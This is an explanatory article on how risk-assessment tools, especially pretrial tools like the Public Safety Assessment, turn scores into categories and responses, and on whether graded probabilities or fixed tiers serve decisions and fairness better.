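# How the output categories of AI decision-support tools shape downstream harm

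## From score to category to action

A decision-support tool is software, or sometimes only a points sheet, that helps an institution decide what to do about a person or a case. Courts use such tools to help decide whom to release before trial, emergency departments to help decide who can wait, and online platforms to help decide which posts and accounts to act on. The model can be anything from a short sum of points to a large language model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats all these tools as one family because in each case a prediction about an individual informs an institution's decision.

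Many of these tools give the decision-maker one of a few categories, such as "high risk" or "triage level 3", instead of a probability. The institution has often decided in advance how to respond to each category, for example with release, supervision, a hospital bed or an account ban. Even when the model predicts well, people can be harmed if the cutoff between "medium" and "high" is in the wrong place or if the response to "high" makes matters worse.

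### Four steps, and who decides each one

Four steps lead from the data to the consequence. First, a model computes a numerical score for the case. Cut points, the scores at which one category ends and the next begins, determine the case's category, also called a tier. A response rule, which is a table or policy, then assigns a response to that category. Finally, a person or a computer system either carries out the response or does not.

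The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's guide *What Is Risk Assessment* divides nearly the same sequence into "four Cs": collecting information, calculating scores, classifying individuals and customizing the response. (It counts data collection separately and combines the last two steps of the earlier sequence.) The guide's fictitious tool gives up to two points for each answer about factors such as age, criminal record, work and family support. A total of 0 to 2 means low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 to 8 high.

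Developers make most of the choices in the first step, including what the score predicts. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, found that sentencing tools said to measure the risk of reoffending predict quite different things. COMPAS, a commercial product, predicts any arrest, even for a misdemeanor, within about two years, while the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide predicts violent reoffending within five. Front-line staff also affect the score, because they enter the answers. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States. Virginia's form asks whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week, and one officer told Riley that he counts such work whether or not the person pays tax on it. A colleague who counted only taxed work would give a defendant with an untaxed job a different score.

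The developer usually sets the cut points as well. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a risk profile for Dutch student grants that used simple arithmetic. The profile added two factors, based on age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplied the sum by a factor for the type of education, which was 1.0 for higher professional courses and 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels. Scores of 60 to 79 meant "high risk" of an improper grant, and scores of 80 to 180 meant "very high risk". A student whose first two factors summed to 70 was therefore "high risk" on a higher professional course but "very high risk", with a score of 84, on a course at the lowest vocational levels. Scores of zero went into a sixth category, "unknown risk".

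A missing output also has consequences. When a Virginia defendant has no score because the jail interview never took place, judges may take this as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate, according to Riley. Some officers suspected that jail staff had reported refusals to avoid arranging the interview.

An agency, a court or a legislature is normally responsible for the third step. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in dozens of US counties, produces one score for failure to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. These outputs don't include a recommendation. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), tells each jurisdiction to assemble judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and others to write the response rule, which pretrial workers call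 a matrix. Legislatures sometimes write the rule themselves, as Kentucky's did for bail in 2011, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025).

A response rule can also use facts that the score leaves out. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial* includes a sample matrix from Mesa County, Colorado, that combines risk level with the seriousness of the charge. In that matrix, only violent felony charges carry a presumption of detention, so two people in the same risk tier can face very different responses.

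A judge, pretrial officer, nurse or moderator carries out the fourth step, or a program does it automatically. People at this step can override the rule by departing from the response it assigns. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who formally overrides the rule must give the court a written reason. But Riley also heard of informal changes to the inputs that have the same effect and may leave no digital trace.

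### Prediction, category and recommendation

People often use the word "algorithm" for three different things: a prediction ("Of 100 people with this score, 30 had the event"), a category ("High risk"), and a recommendation ("Release only with weekly check-ins").

Converting a prediction into a category loses information. In the Justice Department's fictitious example, 60% of people with exactly 6 points reoffended. The figure rises to 80% when they are grouped with people who have 7 or 8 points in a "high" tier. Both figures are correct, but a judge who hears only the second will think worse of a defendant with 6 points.

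Turning a category into a recommendation requires a value judgment that the data do not contain. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation "a normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that many different recommendations fit the same prediction. Using the same model, one county might respond to a 30% risk of a missed court date by sending the defendant a text message, and another by jailing them.

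Albright also places decision settings on a scale by how much they rely on an algorithm. At one end people get no algorithmic information. Next come settings in which they see a prediction, then settings in which they see a prediction with a recommendation, and at the far end a rule decides the outcome. Real systems fill each of the last three places:

- Advisory. The child-protection tool in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, shows workers a number for each child on a referral, gives most prominence to the highest, and plots how often children at each level entered foster care within two years. The worker decides what to do with that. (The screen calls the number a "risk category", though a scale that reaches 17 behaves more like a score.)
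- A recommendation that people can refuse. Virginia's matrix takes the risk level and the type of charge and produces advice to release or detain. The officer may override it, and the judge makes the decision.
- Automatic. A framework for screening payments in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) approves a transaction when its risk score lies below a first threshold, declines it at or above a second, and marks anything in between for review. Each institution sets the two thresholds for itself.

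A system's official place on this scale is a poor guide to how people use it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment program a tool predicted would help each jobseeker most, but they largely ignored the predictions.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people into three tiers by their risk of some event, such as an arrest before trial. The numbers are invented.

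| Tier | People | Share who have the event | Have the event | Never have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 |
| Medium | 300 | 15% | 45 | 255 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 10.5% | 105 | 895 |

An institution that detained all 100 people marked "high" would detain 70 who were never going to have the event, and it would not prevent the 75 events, out of 105, that happen outside the high tier. The low tier produces as many events as the high tier because it holds six times as many people at a sixth of the risk.

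A "high risk" group made up mostly of people who never have the event is a normal result when the event is uncommon and the tool is of ordinary quality. The base rate, which is how often the event happens across all three tiers, is 10.5%, and people in the high tier have almost three times that risk. A common measure of how well a tool ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event ranks above a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5. The three tiers here score about 0.70, in the middle of the 0.60 to 0.80 range that Eaglin reports for most tools in use.

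The tool may also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match how often the event happens. Of the cases given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% have the event. If this tool's manual gives 5%, 15% and 30% for its tiers, it is calibrated. But calibration is a property of groups, so users can't rely on it to identify which 30 of the 100 will have the event.

Calibration also often fails to hold when a tool is used in a new place. If the event is a third as common in every tier in another county, the high tier there holds 10 events among 100 people, and its label means a risk of 10%. Someone could discover that the manual's percentages are wrong by a factor of three by checking them, but the word "high" looks the same as before. APPR warns jurisdictions that they cannot know what their PSA scores mean locally until they have used the tool and analyzed the results. The difference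 can be much larger than in this example. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, and that the resulting thresholds led to over-detention.

### What a better model leaves open

If the model stays the same but the cut point moves so that the old medium tier counts as "high", the new high tier has 400 people and 75 events, a rate of about 19%. If the manual lists 19% as the rate for that tier, the tool is as well calibrated as before. The high tier now includes 71% of the events, up from 29%, and the number of people in it who never have the event rises from 70 to 325. Whether catching 45 more events justifies subjecting 255 more people to the severe response depends on how harmful the event and the response each are, and the scores don't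 measure either. Eaglin likewise argues that validity studies can show whether the people in a tier reoffend at the expected rate, but not how many people should be in it.

Some institutions set the cut point by a statistical target, such as "catch at least 70% of events". *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts such targets, which don't change with the institution's resources, with cut points matched to capacity. In the example, a 70% target puts 400 people in the top tier. If the agency can supervise only 100, the other 300 carry a label that nobody can act on. A cut point matched to capacity avoids this but catches 29% of the events. The Bureau of Justice Assistance leans toward capacity, partly because it finds relatively little empirical guidance on where cut points should go. That is sensible, but it makes who counts as high risk depend on the agency's budget.

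Another habit is to set the cutoff at 50%, because above that point the event is more likely than not. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds this well justified when the model is correctly specified and the two possible mistakes, treating someone who did not need it and failing to treat someone who did, are equally harmful. They are unlikely to be equally harmful when one leads to a needless night in jail and the other to an assault.

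A more accurate model would better inform these choices. Suppose that 60 of the 105 events occur among the 100 people a new model ranks highest. Only 40 people in the high tier would then never have the event, which is an improvement. But someone would still have to decide whether a 60% risk justifies detention or a phone call, and someone would have to act on that decision. Liu and colleagues report that an advising program built on student data raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested little or no effect. The two studies differ too much in method for a direct comparison, but nobody could have inferred either result from the accuracy of the predictions.

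### Three views and where they part

One view is that institutions should use fixed categories with a fixed response to each, so that decisions are consistent. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Structured Decision-Making* asks agencies to spell out "what should be different for people at different risk levels". A second view is that graded estimates should replace categories. *The case against categorical risk estimates* argues that there is no agreement on what level of risk "high" means. A third view is that a prediction about a person should not trigger restrictions without a separate justification. Wang and colleagues would make the developers and the institutions that deploy the tools responsible for providing that justification.

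Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, all of which the 1,000 people can illustrate.

- Do labels change decisions? Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, ask why decision-makers so often fail to use risk information consistently. If a judge would detain the same people without ever seeing the word "high", the position of the cut point hardly matters in that courtroom.
- Does the attached response help? Supervision that prevents half of the 30 events in the high tier and barely troubles the other 70 people is easy to defend. If it prevents none and costs some of the 70 their jobs, better calibration will not rescue it.
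- How much error does the scale itself add? Two trained people may put the same case in different tiers, and one point on the score can separate a person with the severe response from a person without it.
- Where should severe responses begin? The answer turns on the threshold probability, the risk above which a response does more good than harm. A 30% chance of a missed hearing and a 30% chance of a killing do not call for the same one.
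- How binding should the link from category to response be? Staff who can override the rule may spare some of the 70. They may also bring back the inconsistency that the categories are there to remove.

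## The case for fixed categories tied to fixed responses

The case for fixed categories starts with how inconsistently judges decide without them. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes judges who consider much the same facts about each defendant, such as missed court dates, convictions and drug use. They weigh these facts so differently that people with similar records and charges leave the same court system with different conditions. A risk score alone doesn't fix this, because judges can weigh the score differently too. Garrett and Monahan, who examine this inconsistency in *Judging Risk*, want courts to structure the decision as well as provide the score.

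In the method that the Bureau of Justice Assistance calls structured decision-making, whoever handles a case starts from a table of responses that officials agreed on in advance.

### What a written rule offers

Two people in the same cell of such a table get the same starting point, whichever judge is on duty, and can find out what it was. On Vermont's grid for community supervision, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance reproduces, a person on probation for an offense outside the state's list of violent crimes gets supervision Level 2 with a score of 30 on a standard questionnaire and Level 3 with a score of 31. Someone who thinks the line is in the wrong place, or that an officer has miscounted, can see where the line is and argue about it, which they couldn't do with a judge's private sense of who seems risky.

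This argument works only if the rule is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), written for courts in Arizona, carried a notice forbidding anyone to copy or redistribute it. The foundation had developed the PSA in 2013, and Arnold Ventures, which now manages the foundation, made the tool publicly available in 2018.

Speed matters because American courts usually arraign people within 24 to 36 hours of a jail booking. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, used to rely on a tool that required an interview in the jail, and county staff couldn't interview everyone. In June 2023 the county switched to the PSA, which needs only existing records, and could then assess every adult booked into the jail. Lovins and Magnuson count 34,920 assessments by December 2025. With a matrix, staff can quickly look up the proposed conditions for a person's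 scores.

Tying fixed categories to fixed responses can also help an agency decide who gets an officer's time. The Bureau of Justice Assistance warns that supervising low-risk people too intensively can make their outcomes worse, so a county that spreads supervision evenly may both waste money and do harm. APPR advises sending court reminders to everyone and reserving closer monitoring for the people most likely to miss court or be rearrested. It reads the research as showing that reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent, but concedes that the evidence on monitoring is mixed. A written rule also lets the agency count the people in each cell and work out how many officers it needs.

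### From nine facts to a release condition

APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors that staff look up for each defendant:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offense is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- prior misdemeanor convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
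- a prior sentence to incarceration

Each factor adds points toward predicting one or more of three outcomes, which are missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Lovins and Magnuson give different weights for each prediction. A pending charge adds one point toward missing court but three toward a new arrest, while two or more recent missed hearings add four points toward missing court and two toward a new arrest. The totals can reach 7 for missing court and 13 for a new arrest, and the tool converts each to a score from 1 to 6. Totals of 3 and 4 points toward missing court both become a score of 4, because the developers found no discernible difference in how often the two groups missed court. The total for a new violent arrest runs from 0 to 7, and 4 or more produces the violence flag.

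Suppose a 20-year-old with no convictions and no missed hearings is arrested for a violent offense while a shoplifting charge is pending. The pending charge adds one point toward the risk of missing court, which converts to a court score of 2. Being under 23 adds two points toward the risk of a new arrest and the pending charge adds three, and these five points convert to an arrest score of 4. The violent offense adds two points toward the flag, being 20 or younger at the time of a violent offense adds one, and the pending charge adds one. These four points are enough to trigger the flag.

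The City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* includes a local matrix that combines the two scores into a risk level. A court score of 2 and an arrest score of 4 put a defendant at Risk Level 3, for which the city recommends release with one face-to-face meeting and one phone call a month. The flag raises everyone who has it by one level, so this defendant moves to Level 4, with two meetings and two calls.

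A person with the lowest score on both scales is at Level 1 and goes home without supervision, though the city still texts a reminder 48 hours before each court date. Level 2 involves an initial meeting and a monthly call. A court score of 6 leads to Level 5 whatever the arrest score. Level 5 means a detention hearing and, if the judge releases the person, at least three meetings a month. Eleven of the 36 cells are empty because no set of answers can produce them. For instance, someone with no pending charge, convictions or missed hearings can get points on the arrest scale only for being young, and those two points convert to an arrest score of 2.

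The effect of moving up one level depends on where a person starts. At Level 1, the flag adds a meeting and some phone calls, while at Level 4 it replaces a recommendation of release with a detention hearing.

### The same scores in another place

Arizona's framework used the same PSA outputs differently. Staff added the court score to the arrest score. A total of 2 to 5 meant release on the person's own recognizance, which is a promise to return. Totals of 6, 7 and 8 led to three increasingly strict levels of conditions. For totals of 9 or more, the framework recommended maximum conditions if the judge released the person at all. A violence flag led to maximum conditions regardless of the total.

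The table applies both rules to the person arrested for a violent offense while a shoplifting charge was pending, and varies only the person's age. It assumes the offense is on neither of the lists of charges for which Arizona had special rules.

| Age | Court score | Arrest score | Flag | New Orleans | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Level 4, intensive supervision | Maximum conditions, if released |
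| 21 or 22 | 2 | 4 | No | Level 3, standard supervision | Lowest level of conditions |
| 23 or older | 2 | 3 | No | Level 2, administrative supervision | Own recognizance |

At 20, the flag moves this defendant up one level in New Orleans and three in Arizona. At 23, the same person is supervised in New Orleans but not in Arizona. The two places also weigh court and arrest scores differently. Arizona added the scores, so a court score of 2 with an arrest score of 5 counted the same as the reverse. New Orleans puts the first combination at Level 4 and the second at Level 3.

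Charges widen the gap between the Arizona and New Orleans systems. Under Arizona's framework, a person charged with robbery received maximum conditions even with the lowest possible scores, and a domestic violence charge raised the response by one level. New Orleans' matrix has no separate step for the charge.

APPR leaves the matrix to each jurisdiction, so it would not call this variation a defect. But the variation limits the promise of equal treatment to defendants in the same courthouse. Two defendants with equal scores in different states can be treated differently.

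### What the tables weigh, and whether officials follow them

The quality of a fixed rule depends on the factors it uses and how it weighs them. In *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023) collected the matrices of 29 Indiana counties that all used the same risk tool and coded how each one turned risk and charge into a response. The matrices gave more weight to the charge than to the risk assessment. Assuming judges follow the matrices at typical rates, the researchers estimate that the risk assessment probably explains between 20% and 36% of the variability in decisions. This estimate is rough because it is based on the design of the matrices and an assumption about judges, not on observed decisions. Still, it suggests that a county can adopt a risk tool, follow its matrix and continue to sort people mainly by what the police charged them with.

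Proponents disagree about whether a pretrial matrix should use the seriousness of the charge. The Bureau of Justice Assistance presents it as one of the matrix's two usual factors. APPR says no reliable research supports the idea that people facing more serious charges are more likely to miss court or be arrested again. If APPR is right, a matrix based mainly on charges assigns supervision to the wrong people, and scarce resources are a reason not to use it.

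The evidence that matrices work when officials do follow them is encouraging but hard to interpret. In Virginia, 14 of 29 jurisdictions received a table called the Praxis, which recommended release and supervision according to risk and charge. Pretrial officers had previously relied on subjective assessments. Arnold Ventures (2015) called the results "powerful and clear". But the 14 also received training and continuing technical help, so comparing them with the other 15 can't isolate the table's effect. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reports that Florida's juvenile justice department found better outcomes among young people placed within its matrix than among those placed outside it. Officials may well have gone outside the matrix for young people in the most difficult circumstances, which would produce the same pattern.

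*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) reports less favorable results. The study used jail and pretrial records from 2017 and 2018 to follow 8,486 people in a large southeastern county. Pretrial officers recommended detention for 78% of them, and judges detained 39%. The judges' decisions matched the officers' recommendations in 53% of cases. When they differed, the judges were usually more lenient. They released 3,635 people against a recommendation to detain and detained 352 against a recommendation to release.

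Yet the county's matrix contained no recommendation to detain anyone. Officers added that recommendation themselves, including for 52% of the people with the lowest possible score for missing court. So the 53% measures how often judges agreed with officers, and is weak evidence of how often anybody followed the matrix.

The study also leaves it unclear whether following the recommendations helps. Among 1,575 people whom judges released and whose cases had closed, 17.1% of those released against the officers' advice had a new arrest, compared with 7.1% of those whom the officers had also wanted to release. About 83% of the people released against advice therefore had no new arrest. After the researchers controlled for PSA scores, age and other characteristics, agreement between judge and officer was not significantly associated with missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests, so the raw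 gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

### Where proponents would stop

The proponents' own position has become more restrictive over time. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance issued in 2021 mainly for places that had adopted the tool before 2018, asks them to change four things about their matrices:

- No detention. The judge first decides, under the law and with a proper hearing, whether to release the person. The matrix comes in only afterwards, to help choose conditions.
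- No money bail. APPR finds no good evidence that it improves court appearance or public safety, and people with little money stay in jail because of it.
- No automatic increase for a serious charge or any other preset reason. Judges can still respond to particular facts in a particular case.
- No red or orange cells. Most people succeed on release even with high scores, and alarming colors may worry judges needlessly.

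New Orleans' treatment of the violence flag breaks the third of these rules, and Arizona's charge lists and red cells break the third and fourth. New Orleans' Level 5 is a borderline case. It recommends only a hearing, but it still lets a score start a process that can end in detention.

The fixed responses are defaults. APPR calls the conditions in a matrix "presumptive" and objects to the word "recommendations". These conditions are what local officials think appropriate for a typical person with those scores when the judge knows nothing else. Judges should depart from them when they know more, but APPR wants jurisdictions to limit the types of situation that count as exceptions. Its examples leave electronic monitoring out of the presumptive levels, so a judge must have a reason to think it would help the individual before ordering it.

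### One scale for every tool

Even within one tool, a higher score need not mean a higher risk. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found that 14.5% of people with a court score of 1 missed a hearing, compared with 43.6% of those with a score of 5 and 43.2% of those with a score of 6. Tools used elsewhere in criminal justice differ in the number and names of their tiers, and "high" on one may correspond to "moderate" on another.

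*A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues, 2017) proposes that all risk tools used in prisons, probation and parole report on the same five-level scale, so that staff in different agencies mean the same thing by the same label. Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) draws on this proposal and defines the highest level by a reoffending rate of 85% or more, with an average of 90%. For people at this level, the table specifies long-term intensive intervention with weekly monitoring. It also lists the expected outcome, which is that reoffending will stay above average, though some people will move down a level or two.

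This does much to answer the complaint that nobody agrees what "high risk" means, because an officer who reads the row sees the label, the rate behind it and the reason for the response together. The claim that a level means the same thing whichever tool produced it is uncertain. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* treats this as an open empirical question, because the tools differ widely in what they measure and a shared label can hide the difference. A shared scale also makes a false equivalence harder to notice, since two agencies that both write "Level V" have no obvious reason to compare their data.

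### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to tying fixed responses to fixed categories is that a mistaken rule affects everyone it covers, while a judge with a mistaken belief about young defendants affects only one courtroom. Because the rule is applied consistently, nobody can escape the mistake by drawing a different judge.

The violence flag shows how this can happen. In Lovins and Magnuson's sample of 7,077 people, 10.1% of the 485 with the flag were later arrested for a violent offense, compared with 5.8% of the rest. That is about 49 people with the flag and 382 without it. A rule like New Orleans' would have raised the level of about 436 people who were not later arrested for a violent offense, and missed almost nine-tenths of those who were. The flag's AUC was 0.524, barely better than chance. New Orleans' own figures could be better or worse, but according to Lovins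 and Magnuson, jurisdictions across the country have consistently found the flag unreliable and prone to overstate the risk of violence.

Proponents answer that people can correct a written rule, and that one correction then applies to every case. Multnomah County is their best example. When it adopted the PSA, its officials decided to compute the flag but leave it off the reports that judges see, and to test it on local data first. The test results supported their decision. Corrections can also be made centrally. After feedback from people using the tool, APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) clarified, among other things, that staff should score a pending charge as of the time of arrest. The Bureau of Justice Assistance also treats frequent overrides as a warning that the agency needs to rebuild agreement or change the matrix.

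This is a good answer where somebody collects the data and has the authority to act on them. It accounts less well for how long people live with the mistake before it is corrected. In 2018, Arnold Ventures replaced the early frameworks, which recommended a decision for each combination of scores and charges. Three years later, APPR was still urging the places that had adopted the early frameworks to stop using them.

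## The case for graded estimates in place of categories

Critics of categories want tools to report a probability, or at least a finely graded score, and let the people responsible for the decision choose the risk at which to act. Part of the argument in *The case against categorical risk estimates* is about who is entitled to make that choice. Calling someone "high risk" involves judging how bad it would be to confine a harmless person and how bad it would be to release a dangerous one. The article argues that science cannot supply that judgment and that in a jury trial it belongs to the jury. It adds that sorting a continuous estimate into tiers doesn't make it predict any better. Yet the two most common forensic instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require evaluators to report a category.

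### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose a response costs h for everyone who receives it, and prevents a loss L whenever it reaches someone who would otherwise have had the event. For a person with risk p, the expected benefit is p × L and the cost is h. The response does more good than harm when pL is greater than h, which is the same as

p > h/L.

The ratio h/L is the threshold probability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of weighing harms to a 1922 paper on weather warnings and shows that h/L is the best threshold for a calibrated model.

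Medical writers often start from a different formula. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, divide the harm of an unneeded intervention by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of a needed one. An unneeded response does harm h and a needed one has a net benefit of L − h, so the formula gives h/(h + L − h), which is h/L again.

Suppose that h = 1 and L = 6 for the 1,000 people in the earlier example, so the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%. Suppose also that the medium tier, which has an average risk of 15%, consists of 150 people at 9% and 150 at 21%.

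| Group | People | Risk | Loss prevented | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 180 | 600 | −420 |
| Medium, whole tier | 300 | 15% | 270 | 300 | −30 |
| Medium, lower half | 150 | 9% | 81 | 150 | −69 |
| Medium, upper half | 150 | 21% | 189 | 150 | +39 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 180 | 100 | +80 |

An official who sees only three labels does best to act on the high tier and leave the medium tier alone, for a net gain of 80. An official who can tell the two halves of the medium tier apart gains 119, almost 50% more. Yet splitting the medium tier barely changes the usual accuracy statistic, the AUC, which rises from 0.70 to 0.71.

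L covers only the loss that the response actually prevents. If supervision stops half of the events it is aimed at, L falls from 6 to 3 and the threshold doubles to 33%. Acting on the high tier then loses 10. (The formula also assumes that the agency has room to act on everyone above the threshold.)

### Whose costs, and whose losses

People differ in h and L. If h is 1, someone who puts the loss at 12 has a threshold of 8.3% and would act on both halves of the medium tier. Someone who puts it at 4 has a threshold of 25% and would act on neither. Both can decide from the label "medium", but people whose threshold lies between 9% and 21% cannot. Moving the cut point to 16.7% would help those with h = 1 and L = 6, but a person with a threshold of 25% might then need a different cut inside the high tier. A scheme that suited everybody would need a cut point at every person's threshold, which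 would make it close to a continuous scale.

VENUSS, a scoring system for kidney cancer, is a real case with almost the same numbers. It groups patients by the risk that the cancer will return within five years of surgery. Tan and Assel (2020), in *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models*, point out that its "intermediate" group has an average risk of 15.4%, but a patient in it may have a risk anywhere from 10% to 25%. They imagine one patient who dreads cancer and would accept further treatment at a risk of 5%, and another who dreads the treatment and would want it only above 35%. The label is enough for both, because every risk in the group is above 5% and below 35%. A patient with a threshold of 15% needs an individual estimate, because the group average favors treatment even if that patient's own risk is 10%. Tan and Assel still think the groups are useful for deciding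 who can enter a clinical trial, but they see little reason to keep them for individual care now that a web calculator can work out each patient's risk.

Experts can disagree about thresholds, just as patients do. Flores and colleagues list three thresholds for offering the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer: 1.66% in older standards, 2% in much of the literature, and 3% from the US Preventive Services Task Force. A woman with a risk of 2.5% qualifies under the first two. If her report gives that figure, she and her doctor can at least see how the disagreement affects her.

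Wynants and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of threshold, using a model called ADNEX that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. By their rough estimates, 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those with a detected one, so detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Unneeded surgery seriously harms 5%. The threshold for surgery is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Minimizing the number of wrong classifications in the same data would put it at 31%. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, of whom about 410 have cancer, their figures imply that the higher threshold would miss about 41 more cancers and avoid about 142 unneeded operations. On the same estimates, delay would seriously harm roughly 33 more women, and surgery would harm 7 fewer. If a clinic set the threshold at 41%, the share of women in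 the data who had cancer, it would label a woman with a 30% chance of a malignant tumor "low risk".

In all these cases, the same person bears the burden of treatment and the harm of going without it, so it makes sense to let her choose. But in pretrial release, the defendant bears the burden of detention, a possible victim bears the harm of a violent crime, and the judge bears neither. If one judge has a threshold of 10% and another has 25%, the outcome for a defendant at 21% will again depend on which judge is on duty, which is the inconsistency that matrices are meant to reduce. A court could report fine-grained estimates and still set one public threshold for each response. That would keep most of the formula's benefits, but it would give up the idea that each decision-maker should set the threshold.

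### What pooling does to a disadvantaged group

Supporters of simple categories often expect them to be fairer, since anyone can inspect them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove two results that make this doubtful. In their model an institution ranks people by merit and admits them from the top until it runs out of places. Pretrial release fits the model if merit means the chance of having no event and admission means release. There is an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, and the proofs rest on four assumptions:

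- Two people with the same features have the same merit, whichever group they belong to.
- D is at a disadvantage at every level. The higher the merit, the more A outnumbers D relative to the levels below.
- Different sets of people don't have exactly the same average merit by coincidence.
- The simplified tool pools some people of different merit and gives everyone in a pool the pool's true average.

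Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the average merit of the people admitted "efficiency" and the share who come from group D "equity". Their first theorem covers tools that pool people by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does. It also covers any pooling that ignores group membership, including dividing a score into tiers. For every such tool, another rule does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number.

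The medium tier can illustrate this. Suppose its 300 people divide as follows.

| Group | People at 9% risk | People at 21% risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 13% |
| D | 50 | 100 | 17% |

The court can release 50 of them. If it knows only that all 300 are "medium", it may as well choose by lottery, which would release about 25 people from D and lead to 7.5 events on average. If it instead releases the 50 members of D with a risk of 9%, everyone released comes from D and the expected number of events falls to 4.5. If the court can release more than 50 people, it can choose the rest by lottery from the other 250. Until all 300 are released, this rule releases more people from D and leads to fewer events on average than a lottery among all 300.

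The second theorem concerns when officials have a reason to consider group membership. An official who knows each person's exact risk gains nothing by also knowing their group. An official who sees only "medium" does gain information, since members of D in this tier have an average risk of 17% and members of A 13%. With the threshold at 16.7%, the policy with the largest net gain is to impose the response on all 150 members of D in the tier and on nobody from A. The net gain is only 3, and the policy imposes the response on 50 members of D whose risk is 9% while sparing 100 members of A with the same risk.

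Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see applicants' records.

Releasing people by exact score is safer than the lottery but less equal, so the first theorem doesn't show that exact scores are fairer than tiers. If the court releases people strictly in order of risk, the 50 places go to people at 9%, only a third of whom belong to D, whereas the lottery gave D half. The rule that beats the lottery on both safety and equality uses group membership in D's favor, which the law may forbid when the groups are, for example, racial. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also construct a case in which both results can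 fail because D has lower average merit but isn't behind at every level. The first assumption looks doubtful for arrest data, because if police arrest members of one group for conduct that they overlook in another, two people with the same record don't have the same risk. The second theorem seems the more useful warning for anyone designing tiers, because it shows how tiers can give officials a reason to start treating group membership as evidence.

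### Grouping the inputs

Statisticians also object to grouping the values of a model's inputs. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, find that the common practice of splitting a variable such as age into two groups considerably reduces statistical power. It also leaves residual confounding. People over 50 still differ in age, so age continues to distort the estimated effects of other factors. Searching the data for the "optimal" cut point seriously biases the results. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* compares the information lost in a two-way split to throwing away a third of the data.

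A split also creates a jump in predicted risk that matches no real change. Under the PSA, for example, a defendant's predicted risk of a new arrest drops on their 23rd birthday.

Even so, researchers still group continuous inputs into categories. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, found that 67 of 118 studies had done this with at least one input, and 56 of the 67 gave no reason. In *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) suggest three explanations: simplicity, ignorance of the alternatives and a wish to get the model into use. The last is partly convincing for a points sheet that staff fill in by hand, but much less so for software.

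A developer can keep age continuous inside the model and still print "medium" at the end, so none of this settles how a tool should present its result. Wynants and colleagues advise anyone who wants groups to form them at that last step, from the predicted risk.

### How people read words and numbers

The case for numbers also depends on people understanding them better than words. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* summarizes research finding that professionals vary widely in what they take "high risk" to mean, and that similar tools for assessing the risk of sexual offending don't always put the same person in corresponding categories. *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that mock jurors told only that a defendant was at "medium risk" severely overestimated the likelihood of violence.

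But the overestimate had no detectable effect on the mock jurors' choices about sentencing and release, which were similar whichever format they saw. If that holds in real courtrooms, using numbers instead of categories would correct people's beliefs without changing outcomes for defendants.

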